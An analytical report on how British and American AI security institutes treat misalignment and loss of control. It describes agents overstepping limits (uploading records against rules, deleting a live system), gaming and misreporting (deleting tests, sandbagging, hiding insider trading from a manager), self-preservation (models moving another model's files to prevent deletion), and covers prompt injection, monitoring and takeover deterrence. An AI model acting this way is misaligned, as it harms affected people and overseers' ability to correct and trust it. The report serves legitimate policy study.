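# Misalignment and loss of control in government AI security mandates

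## The two institutes and the terms of the debate

In November 2023 the British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In February 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Four months later the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name and directed it toward dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither change of name settled what would happen to research on misalignment, the fault that leads an AI system to act against the wishes of the people who run it, without a criminal or foreign government behind it. If misalignment goes far enough, people may lose control of the system altogether. Security agencies have long practice in stopping hostile people but much less in dealing with a product that pursues the wrong goal by itself.

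### What the governments set up in 2023

Britain announced its institute first, by a few days, when the prime minister made the plan public on 26 October 2023. A week later, the science secretary told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the institute was the more permanent form of an existing government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the mission as minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would test advanced systems, do its own safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

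The same paper divides the early tests into four areas:

- how far AI systems could help malicious people with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation
- harms to society, such as bias, manipulation and psychological damage
- how well the safeguards on AI systems hold up against people determined to break them
- loss of control, where testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to make copies of itself without help, or to adapt when people try to intervene

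From the start, British officials distinguished between malicious users and uncontrollable systems. They also wrote that both safety and security were in scope, which matters for judging how much the later name change altered.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute the same week, on 1 November, in a speech at the US Embassy in London, while Britain was hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the lead on the government's AI safety work, particularly on evaluating the most advanced models. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as a chatbot.) Its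 tasks, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, focused on standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated material.

### The new names

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced the first renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and kept the initials AISI. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. It also announces a new criminal misuse team that will work with the interior ministry, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

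Kyle insisted in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. They were mostly right, but one of the founding paper's four headings had covered bias and other social harms, and that heading was now gone. The AI Security Institute began in the science department, but the government's web page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

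On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted its evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would remain inside the agency and act as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

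The American body then changed its name again, this time because of a change in federal terminology unrelated to safety or security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The legal definition is unchanged, so SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition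 for Congress.

Readers of American documents can misread the term "superintelligence". In the research literature it means a system far more capable than any human, but in a federal document after September 2026 it may mean any AI, including a spam filter.

NIST complied by the next day, retitling its long-standing topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October the center had a matching name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Nearly all of the center's work since its turn toward security predates that autumn, so CAISI remains the more useful label for it in both periods.

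### Alignment, control, misuse and scheming

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. For example, if a programmer asks a model to fix software that fails its tests, an aligned model repairs the fault, but a misaligned model might delete the tests and report success.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot reach, so that shutting down the original would no longer stop it. British officials have consistently used the term in this sense. The founding paper describes human overseers who can no longer constrain a system's behavior, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a situation in which "autonomous AI systems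 evade human oversight".

Misalignment does not imply loss of control. A model that deletes a programmer's tests is misaligned but still under control, since the programmer can restore the files and switch it off. Whether people can lose control without misalignment is more contentious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises writers on the subject for seldom explaining what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything, and the paper concludes that such losses have been possible for a long time. The criticism seems fair to much of the literature the paper surveys, but so broad a definition gives a government laboratory little guidance on what to test. British officials have kept to the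 narrower meaning, control over the AI system itself.

Misuse is harm done by a person using an AI system as a tool, as when a fraudster has a model write thousands of messages in the style of a bank.

Scheming means hiding one's real aims from overseers in order to pursue them. A model would be scheming if it deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking skills because a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. This possibility is a particular problem for a body whose main job is testing, because a scheming model's results would reflect only the abilities it chose to show.

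### Three causes of the same harm

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can plan and act as well as answer. If a company lets an agent handle its email and then discovers that the agent has sent customer records to an outside server, there are at least three ways this could have happened.

An employee may have told the agent to do it, intending to sell the records. That case is misuse, because the agent did what its user asked and the employee is at fault.

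Or an outsider may have turned the agent against the company by hiding an instruction in an incoming email, which the agent read and followed. Attackers can also do this much earlier, by tampering with the model's training data.

An AI agent can act against its operators' wishes even when no one has misused it or tampered with it. Suppose a company wants a sales analysis by noon. The agent finds an outside service that would finish the job faster and uploads the records there, although no one asked it to and a rule forbids it.

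The customers lose their privacy in every version, but the remedies have little in common. Police can pursue the employee, and engineers can screen incoming email and shut the attacker out. If nobody corrupted the agent, the fault lies in what it learned to pursue or how far it will go to get it, so the company has to retrain it, restrict its access, or monitor it more closely. Investigators may need time to work out which kind of case they have, since an agent that followed a well-hidden instruction can look a lot like one that acted unprompted.

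Ministers have recognized the distinction. Kyle's written statement to the UK Parliament ten days after the renaming, *AI Security Institute* (2025), cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Some companies make a similar distinction. Chin and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats malicious use and loss of control as its two major categories of risk. Few dispute that misuse and outside attack belong in a security mission, since both involve an adversary. The dispute over the new security mandates is about whether they also cover risks from an uncorrupted model.

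### What a mandate can and cannot do

A mandate is the official text that sets out what a government body is for and what it should work on. For these two institutes, the main texts are policy papers, press releases and ministers' statements.

Such texts influence where people, money and access go. The British announcement of February 2025 created a new team on criminal misuse. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of publicly funded computing power, and access to leading models before their release. The mandate is the starting point for deciding which questions these resources go toward answering. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

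Such a mandate does not give an institute power over companies. According to its founding paper, the British institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe, and bears no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies were to share information voluntarily. CAISI has a role in the American government's framework for pre-deployment testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but evaluating a model does not in itself give CAISI the power to stop its deployment.

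A mandate also does not determine everything that staff do. The British press release of February 2025 does not mention alignment, but the institute lists it among its research areas. It also lists "control", which it describes as overseeing AI systems even when they are somewhat misaligned, and "autonomy", which includes whether systems can copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. Anyone who read only the press release would have concluded that this work was over. A body can also struggle to carry out the tasks in its mandate. CAISI is supposed to evaluate advanced models, but as of early November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, although the center still belonged to the Commerce Department.

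The wording of a mandate still matters. Work that no official text names is probably easier to cut, because no minister has to explain why it stopped. But budgets, published tests and responses to real incidents are often better evidence of what a government is doing on misalignment.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1 November 2023: Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London.
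- 2 November 2023: The British government publishes the founding paper of its AI Safety Institute.
- 14 February 2025: Kyle renames the British body the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the American body will become CAISI.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- 12 October 2026: Reuters, citing The Information, reports a plan to move three senior officials of the center, by now CAISSI, to the White House. On the same day the British government announces work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.
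- 24 November 2026: The American center seeks comments, until 22 February, on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help.
- 30 November 2026: AISI publishes a letter from its directors to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

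## Can a misaligned AI count as a security threat?

The answer depends first on whose definition of a threat one uses. Britain's National Protective Security Authority advises organizations on guarding against terrorism, spying and sabotage. Its *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) defines a threat as "the intent and capability of a hostile actor" to act against an organization. A misaligned model fits that definition badly, because it is doubtful that a model is hostile, or an actor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat much more broadly, as "any circumstance or event" that could do harm through an information system. *Threat Source and Event Identification*, The Art of Service's summary of NIST's guide to risk assessment, lists adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental sources of threats, and classes software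 failure as structural. An American official could therefore put a misaligned model on a list of threats without deciding whether it intends anything.

NIST defines a threat broadly enough to include a failing hard drive, so meeting that definition would do little to show that a misaligned model belongs under a government security mandate. The stronger claim is that a misaligned model resembles an adversary closely enough for methods built against adversaries to work on it. Those methods start from an attacker's capability, opportunity and intent.

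### Capability, opportunity and intent

Capability means the skills and resources to do harm, and there is little doubt that a misaligned AI can meet this condition. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. It cut its own running costs tenfold without being prompted. It also made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, which nobody noticed until they read the logs. The agent was not pursuing a misaligned goal, but a misaligned agent would have the same skills. In 2026, agents being tested also broke into outside companies' systems.

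Opportunity means being in a position to use those skills. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, counts it as part of capability, while NPSA asks separately whether staff have the access an attack would need. An organization that deploys an agent gives it access that an outside attacker would have to work for. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that AI models now run on the American military's classified networks, and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that organizations choose AI over people partly because it can process far more data, so its work requires wide access. They also expect this access to grow, since an agent might persuade a systems manager that it needs more to finish its work.

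Intent is much harder. MITRE breaks it down into the outcomes an adversary seeks and the consequences it wants to avoid. A misaligned model arguably seeks an outcome, but Martin and Mercer are wary of going further than that. They discuss an experiment in which a model traded a stock on an insider tip, although management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason from its manager. In their view this need not be deceit in the human sense. The model had the goal of making money, and it pursued that goal without relying on the obvious human inference that one should do what management wants in order to keep one's job.

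Others object to the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Bollinger and colleagues, who wrote a full threat profile of an uncontrolled agent, concede that AI systems do not have intentions as people do. They cite a critique by Summerfield and colleagues that likens the use of mental terms in AI safety research to 1970s claims that apes had learned to use language.

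These doubts matter less to a defender than they may seem to, because an agency cares about intent mostly as a predictor of behavior. Someone determined to get a file will try another route when the first one closes, and will try not to be seen. Testers can check a model for both behaviors by blocking its route or by letting it appear that nobody is watching. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Loss of control is adversarial if the system adapts and works against the people trying to stop it. It is accidental if the trouble ends once someone breaks the connections that cause it, as when automated systems compete for electricity faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, and a planned series of escalating measures for adversarial cases.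 People can observe whether a system adapts, so a network defender can manage without knowing its state of mind, though a criminal court would still want to know it.

### What the harm looks like

Information security protects three properties of a system: confidentiality (only the right people see the data), integrity (nobody changes it improperly) and availability (the system works when people need it). *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the same three properties to describe the harm an insider can do.

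A misaligned agent can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Uploading customer records breaches confidentiality, and deleting failed tests damages integrity. Bollinger and colleagues describe a loss of availability in December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, and the service was down for 13 hours.

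The three standard security properties do not fully cover misalignment. Bollinger and colleagues also imagine a defense ministry that hands its supply chains to an AI system. The system pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and gives plausible reasons when asked. Six months later, front-line units run short in the middle of a war. This could happen without anyone stealing a secret or corrupting a database, and the system might have run perfectly throughout. But the ministry has lost the power to decide where its own supplies go, a loss that none of the three properties describes. A security body that worked only from those properties could miss it, which is a good reason for a mandate to name loss of control separately.

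### The agent, the analyst and the hacker

Suppose a government department gives an AI agent access to a shared drive so it can write briefings. Without being asked, the agent starts copying personnel files to an outside server. During training, graders had given higher marks to more detailed briefings, and the model had learned to collect everything it could access and store it wherever there was room. An analyst in the department who means to sell the files might copy them too, as might a foreign intelligence officer who has stolen the analyst's password.

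The hacker has to break in, and every attempt is a chance to catch him. The analyst was given access after passing a background check, and the AI agent was given access when the department bought it and the department's technicians set up its account. Firewalls and login checks do nothing to stop either of them.

The analyst probably joined with no plan to steal anything. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn after they are hired and that deliberate infiltration is less common. The agent in this example already had its habit when it was installed, so a good test beforehand might have exposed it. But an agent can also change after installation, through new data or through instructions that well-meaning developers keep rewriting, and a test before installation would miss those changes.

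Once the copying starts, the three cases look similar in the logs, because each shows a valid account reading files it has permission to read. Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that with legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" malice from a mistake or a stolen account. An alarm for unusual volume would probably catch the analyst, since no analyst reads 40,000 files overnight, but that volume might be normal for an agent. Reading 40,000 files for a four-page briefing would still count as over-thoroughness, meaning far more work than the task requires, which experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested looking for.

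The hacker and the analyst will try to hide, but this agent may not, since nothing in its training marked the copying as wrong. That would make it the easiest of the three to catch. A scheming agent could be the hardest to catch, since, as Martin and Mercer observe, its training data has probably included every insider case on the public record.

A security officer can stop all three by disabling their accounts. But the hacker may have left himself another way in, the analyst may have copies at home, and other departments may have installed the agent's model, which will tend to behave the same way there.

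The cases differ most in what happens afterward. Police can question and charge the analyst. The government can publicly blame the hacker's employers and sanction them. Investigators can't charge the agent, but they can rerun the same night a hundred times, changing one detail at a time, to see what sets off the copying, which they could never do with a person. Martin and Mercer think evaluating a model might take a day, given enough resources, while soundly judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. The supplier then has to retrain the model, which no security officer can do.

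### The case for inclusion

A leak harms the person whose file is exposed just as much when software causes it as when a human does. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, build their argument on this point. They reduce the American definitions of an insider to two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security, and argue that AI models now meet both.

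CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* does not require malice, since an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Britain's NPSA has moved in the same direction. Until May 2023, it defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. It now counts anyone with authorized access as an insider, and reserves "insider threat" for those who intend to cause harm or are likely to. NPSA said its research had found that both unintentional and deliberate acts caused harm. The change had nothing to do with AI, but the new definition of "insider threat" could cover a model that is likely to cause harm, even if it has no intentions.

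Both agencies' definitions of an insider still exclude models because they use the word "person". Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap, since the vetting and monitoring that governments apply to cleared staff may not extend to a model with the same access. CISA could have closed the gap in September 2026, when it revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. But Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI deals with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Several of the security executives who spoke to SecureWorld thought AI agents with broad permissions were a serious gap. Some of them sell products for managing such permissions, but the gap is clear from the guide's scope.

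Officials can use the proposed defenses without believing that AI models have intentions. Bollinger and colleagues based their threat profile on the Diamond Model, a standard method for analyzing computer intrusions, which describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They chose it because it relies on what analysts can observe and still works when some details, such as the motive, are unknown. Pistillo and colleagues propose that agencies test a model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and restrict it so that it can do no harm even if it gets past the tests and monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviors would lead them to revoke a model's access.

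Cyber agencies have started to treat misaligned AI as a security threat. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, covers goal misalignment and deceptive behavior, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organizations to plan for loss of control of their agents.

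Pistillo and colleagues overstate their case when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. The case of the briefing agent shows that this is wrong as soon as the investigation begins. Much of their evidence of sabotage and blackmail comes from artificial tests, and they acknowledge that models may not behave this way in real use. Their argument still works with the weaker claim that models and people are alike at the points where monitoring and access limits take effect.

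### The case against

Security policy toward people relies heavily on deterrence. Spies risk prison, and governments that hack their neighbors risk retaliation. A model has no liberty or career to lose, and Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether an AI could be meaningfully accountable for its actions. Gruetzemacher thinks a kind of deterrence might still work. If societies harden their infrastructure and prepare credible ways to shut systems down, an AI system weighing a takeover would be less sure of success. This may deter a system that plans takeovers, but it would have no effect on one that copies files out of habit.

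Deterrence makes more sense when aimed at the AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. A company can respond to the threat of damages by changing how it trains and restricts its models. This answers much of the objection, but it relies on liability law, which security agencies do not administer.

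Attribution also changes, since investigators no longer have to find out who did it, as they would with a hacker. Bollinger and colleagues note that when an authorized agent acts, everyone knows which system it was, and the hard part is recognizing its behavior as a compromise when it looks like efficient work.

A more serious objection is that security measures do not address the cause of misalignment. A better firewall does not change what the briefing agent learned in training. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes the related point that agents which took unauthorized actions during British government tests did not need to escape the test environment, because they could already do more than anyone intended. Defenders of the security approach can reply that personnel security does not cure greed either, but limits what greedy people can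 reach. That reply is fair for now, but models, unlike people, become much better at theft from one year to the next. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are cautiously optimistic about controlling agents, think control can keep up only if governments and companies invest enough in it.

Copies of one AI model can share a hidden flaw, which weakens the many insider safeguards that assume people go wrong separately. If one clerk in a thousand is corrupt, and a payment needs two clerks chosen independently, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. If two copies of one model replace the clerks, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying a hidden flaw, either both copies have the flaw or neither does, so the chance that both fail stays close to one in a thousand. Copies might even help each other. Bollinger and colleagues cite research by Potter and colleagues in which models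 moved another model's files to a different server to prevent its deletion. However, one successful repair can also reach every copy.

Finally, the supplier is usually on the government's side. An agency that distrusts a foreign supplier can keep its products out. It cannot easily do that with a domestic company whose model its staff use every day, and it needs that company's logs, training records and engineers to fix a fault. Treating the company as a suspect would make getting that help harder, but trusting it completely would be a mistake because it has reasons to play down faults. Martin and Mercer compare the amount of AI safety research that technology companies fund or conduct to the period when tobacco firms sponsored most research on smoking. Independent testing, with access that the company has agreed to, seems a better model than counterintelligence.

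Treating a misaligned AI as a security threat works reasonably well for detecting and limiting harm. It helps very little in making a model that does not need to be contained, so a government that wants such models has to pay for that research separately.

### Objections from safety researchers and from skeptics

That gap worries many people in AI safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who disagree with them, they see the 2026 incidents as mainly a crisis of alignment, one that will get harder to solve as agents learn to reason covertly. If this view is right, a government that funds only containment and monitoring will see both fail just as the models become dangerous. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, raises a problem within containment itself, which depends on detecting loss of control. The labs locked their systems down quickly after the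 incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the incidents are "primarily a security story". They argue that existing methods would have prevented the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment. They are probably right about the agents of 2026, which they describe as incompetent at hiding their traces, but their argument depends on that incompetence. Monitors become less useful as models get better at concealment, and alignment research takes too long to put off funding it until monitors fail.

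The security frame could also encourage an arms race, since an official whose job is to defend the country against dangerous AI has an obvious reason to want the most powerful AI first. The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues warns that the government's own models might sabotage it, yet ends by urging America to "seize the extraordinary opportunity to accelerate its most critical strategic advantages". But the frame could also support cooperation, because a state that loses control of an AI system is likely to be among its victims. That gives rivals a shared interest they do not have in, say, stolen weapons designs. Gruetzemacher, who borrows freely from military crisis planning, still calls international coordination essential for incidents that cross borders. Which policy the frame supports depends largely on whether officials see the danger in a rival's AI or in their own.

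Skeptics object that loss of control is too speculative for an agency that has real criminals and spies to catch. Bollinger and colleagues found that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others consider it a serious possibility. In June 2026 they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world case of the kind they were modeling. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They want governments to prepare for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. But they concede that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

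The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly. Bollinger and colleagues report that it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. The findings suggest that the behavior occurs outside laboratories, but they are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. People tend to share strange conversations, and part of the increase may reflect more use of agents or more interest in the subject.

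Security agencies do not normally wait for proof before assessing a risk. NPSA's guidance has organizations score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, and recommends that risks of very high impact be among the top priorities. Under that method, uncertainty about loss of control is a reason to give it a low likelihood score, not to leave it off the list.

### What counts as loss of control

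Part of the disagreement over likelihood comes from the term itself. An AI policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that it covers a "very wide spectrum", from a chatbot that gets around a guardrail to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world.

Governments are most likely to come across the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Researchers at the think tank RAND, Apollo Research and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have published their own definitions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which no AI system ever seizes power. The table shows how each of these, and the broad definition by Chin and colleagues, applies to the agent that copied personnel files for a night before someone disabled its account.

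| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Does the file-copying agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, because disabling the account was easy |
| RAND, 2025 | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Only if the files were sensitive enough |
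| IST, 2026 | A system departs so far from its authorized limits that the operator cannot prevent unwanted outcomes or restore an earlier safe state | Not fully, though it could register as an early warning |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Three bands: deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, which is permanent | Yes, probably as a deviation |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | People gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | No, unless it adds to a wider dependence on AI |
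| Chin and colleagues, 2026 | People can no longer set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, since the department failed to keep its files private |

Gruetzemacher adopts the *International AI Safety Report* definition because it covers only catastrophes. That is sensible for emergency planning, but it would be a mistake to base a whole mandate on it. A testing body would have almost nothing to measure until a catastrophe had happened, and its statistics would never include an agent caught before causing one.

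The IST and Apollo definitions suit a security body better. IST's refers to authorized limits, an operator and a safe state to return to, all of which a network administrator can check. It comes with warning levels from 0 to 5, and Chin and colleagues list signs to watch for, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Apollo's bands would let officials record a small failure without calling it a catastrophe, and track whether such failures were becoming more frequent or more severe.

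Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people let AI do more of the work through a long series of decisions, each reasonable by itself. It may matter as much as the other risks discussed here, but a security agency is the wrong body to handle it, because there is no incident to respond to and no system to disconnect.

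## How loss of control stayed in the British security mandate

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he described its work broadly enough to include loss of control, but British ministers never announced that the subject belonged in a security mandate. The institute's own staff added it explicitly within a month. MI5, Parliament and the prime minister have since taken it up, but nobody has put it into law.

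### From the press release to the mission page

Kyle's phrase was "serious AI risks with security implications". The UK government's press release follows it with examples (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse), and in each of them a person does the harm. Kyle's own remarks in the release also concern people, promising protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Loss of control does not appear in the release. But the examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open, and it would be hard to argue that an AI system nobody can shut down has no security implications. Later in the release, officials wrote that the institute would study "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which does not require an adversary.

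The omission was probably a matter of tone. Kyle was presenting AI as a source of economic growth and told the audience in Munich that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists". Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave the same examples. Kyle's written statement to the UK Parliament that day was worded more loosely, referring to the need to mitigate "the risks that AI presents".

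The AI Security Institute's staff were much plainer about loss of control. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the renaming, they published *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It lists "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" directly after misuse by adversaries, and sets out technical work on both. It also advertises jobs on a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse, and on Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control.

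According to the staff, these teams are separate because safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, not to withstand a model that is itself trying to get around them. The Control team therefore studies how to use a model safely even if nobody can be sure of its aims. The institute does not expect that to be enough for much more capable systems, so it also wants alignment research.

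The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, is the fullest of the British texts. It names six areas of risk. "Autonomous Systems" is fourth, after cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that can be used for harm as well as good) and criminal misuse, and before societal resilience and human influence. Its one-line definition covers both misuse that escalates out of control and "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight", which can happen without anyone misusing them.

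The agenda gives two slightly inconsistent criteria for choosing these areas. One passage includes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, while another includes risks that could cause such harm *and* threaten national security. Loss of control meets the first criterion by the size of the harm alone, but to meet the second, somebody also has to show that it is a national security matter. The inconsistency is most likely loose drafting, but a minister who wanted to narrow the institute's work would find the second version useful.

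The societal resilience area, new in 2025, also covers a kind of problem that is hard to place in a security agency, as the previous section discussed. Its researchers want to track "widespread human overreliance on AI systems", instability caused by many AI agents interacting, and the risks of building AI into critical infrastructure. These concerns overlap with the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but are not the same. The body therefore still does some work on a problem with no attacker and no single incident, even though it now has "security" in its name.

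By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's mission page no longer ranked loss of control below crime. Alignment, control and autonomy were three of its seven examples of research areas. Criminal misuse, which had received a new team and the most prominence when the institute was renamed, was not among them. The stated mission, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, would have suited the old Safety Institute just as well. The page is limited evidence, since the research areas listed are only examples and the institute keeps some of its work confidential. Still, the institute was open about doing alignment work under its security name.

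### What the teams do with it

The Autonomous Systems team asks whether models could escape human control and whether they would try. Its researchers borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map the ways control could fail. One of these, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works backward through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. The team then splits each dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks.

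Self-replication, for example, requires several separate skills, and a model that lacks even one of them cannot yet spread across the internet without help. The agenda describes a set of 50 tasks covering these skills, and the institute published a benchmark of this kind, called RepliBench, the same spring. Testing the skills separately gives officials some warning, because they can see the skills improve before any model can combine them.

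Testing whether a model *would* do such a thing is harder. The team wants to measure how inclined models are to preserve themselves, undermine the limits people set on them, and directly cause catastrophic harm, but serious failures may be rare. If a model sabotages its work once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no sabotage. With customers running the model a million times a day, the sabotage would happen about 100 times a day. The agenda therefore lists new ways of sampling rare behavior as a separate research problem.

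The Alignment team's work is more theoretical. It starts from the admission that there are "no known reliable methods" for stopping a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards, and asks how to train systems that would not try. Its first target is honesty. A deceptive system can hide whatever else is wrong with it, whereas researchers could use an honest one to help with the rest of alignment without worrying that it was sabotaging them. (It might still be honest and mistaken, as the agenda points out.)

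The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model will have some property, such as honesty, if it has been trained until further training would change nothing. An ordinary test shows only that the model behaved well on the cases tried. Training can settle too early because the model never tried the better behavior, so the team also needs reasons to believe that the model explored enough.

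One candidate method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed in a 2018 paper. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. The known weakness is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. In 2025 the team was optimistic about solving this problem, though possibly only under strict assumptions that it would then have to relax. This research has little to do with policing, and it is some of the best evidence that the renaming did not change the institute's alignment work. The government also pays outside researchers to study such questions through a program called the Alignment Project.

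The AI Security Institute has published regularly on misaligned behavior since then. In November 2025 staff reported on alignment tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them not yet released. In December they compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In April 2026 they described how they check whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. In September they found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The institute had already encountered the problem itself in July, when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organizations.

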